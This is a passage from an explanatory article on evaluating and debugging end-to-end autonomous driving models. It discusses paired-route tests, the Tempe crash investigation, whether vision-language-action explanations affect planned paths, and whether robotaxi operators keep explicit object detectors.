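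*Fail2Drive* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of an unfamiliar situation by pairing simulated routes that have the same location and traffic and differ in only one feature. To test a model on pedicabs, researchers could have it drive behind an ordinary cyclist and then repeat the drive with a pedicab moving at the same speed. WOD-E2E has no such pairs, so a low score on a rare scene could be due to the object, the junction or the weather.

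### Finding the cause of a failure

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separate components make a driving system easier to interpret and debug. After the Tempe crash, investigators could compare the class and forecast that Uber's system had assigned to Elaine Herzberg at each moment. If the system had produced only a path, they could have seen from its records that it didn't plan to brake, but not whether it had failed to detect her or had predicted that she would stay where she was.

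A written explanation could fill this gap only if it affected the path. *VLADriveBench* (2026) warns that explanations may accompany a model's actions without influencing them, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) says existing driving tests don't check this directly. Investigators could check by editing the explanation and running the model again to see whether the path changes. Seo and Joa cite evidence that such edits change the path in NVIDIA's models. But an explanation that affects the path might still leave out something else that influenced it.

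### Where explicit detection remains

Some end-to-end projects still use a list of classes during training. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) describes one that uses a detector to find important objects in each image by searching for 12 named classes, including cars, bicycles and traffic cones, but not pedicabs. Alpamayo-R1's safety training doesn't need class names, but it needs the positions of obstacles because it penalises paths that hit them.

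Waymo's 2025 article on demonstrably safe AI is the clearest public account from a robotaxi operator of keeping explicit detection in the vehicle. Motional's system also started with detectors when the company described it in 2023, though the design may have changed since. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end networks, but it is unclear from the Axios report on them whether their vehicles also run a detector. If Waabi labels recordings with its FOMO-3D detector, its training would still involve named classes even if the vehicle never used them.

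A company could also combine an end-to-end model with a detector that doesn't assign classes. The model might use general knowledge to predict that a pedicab will stop for passengers, while a separate check would use only the pedicab's measured position, size and speed. With the settings used earlier, Mobileye's following-distance rule would reject the path in which the car brakes a second late, even though that path scores 10 out of 10 on Waymo's test.
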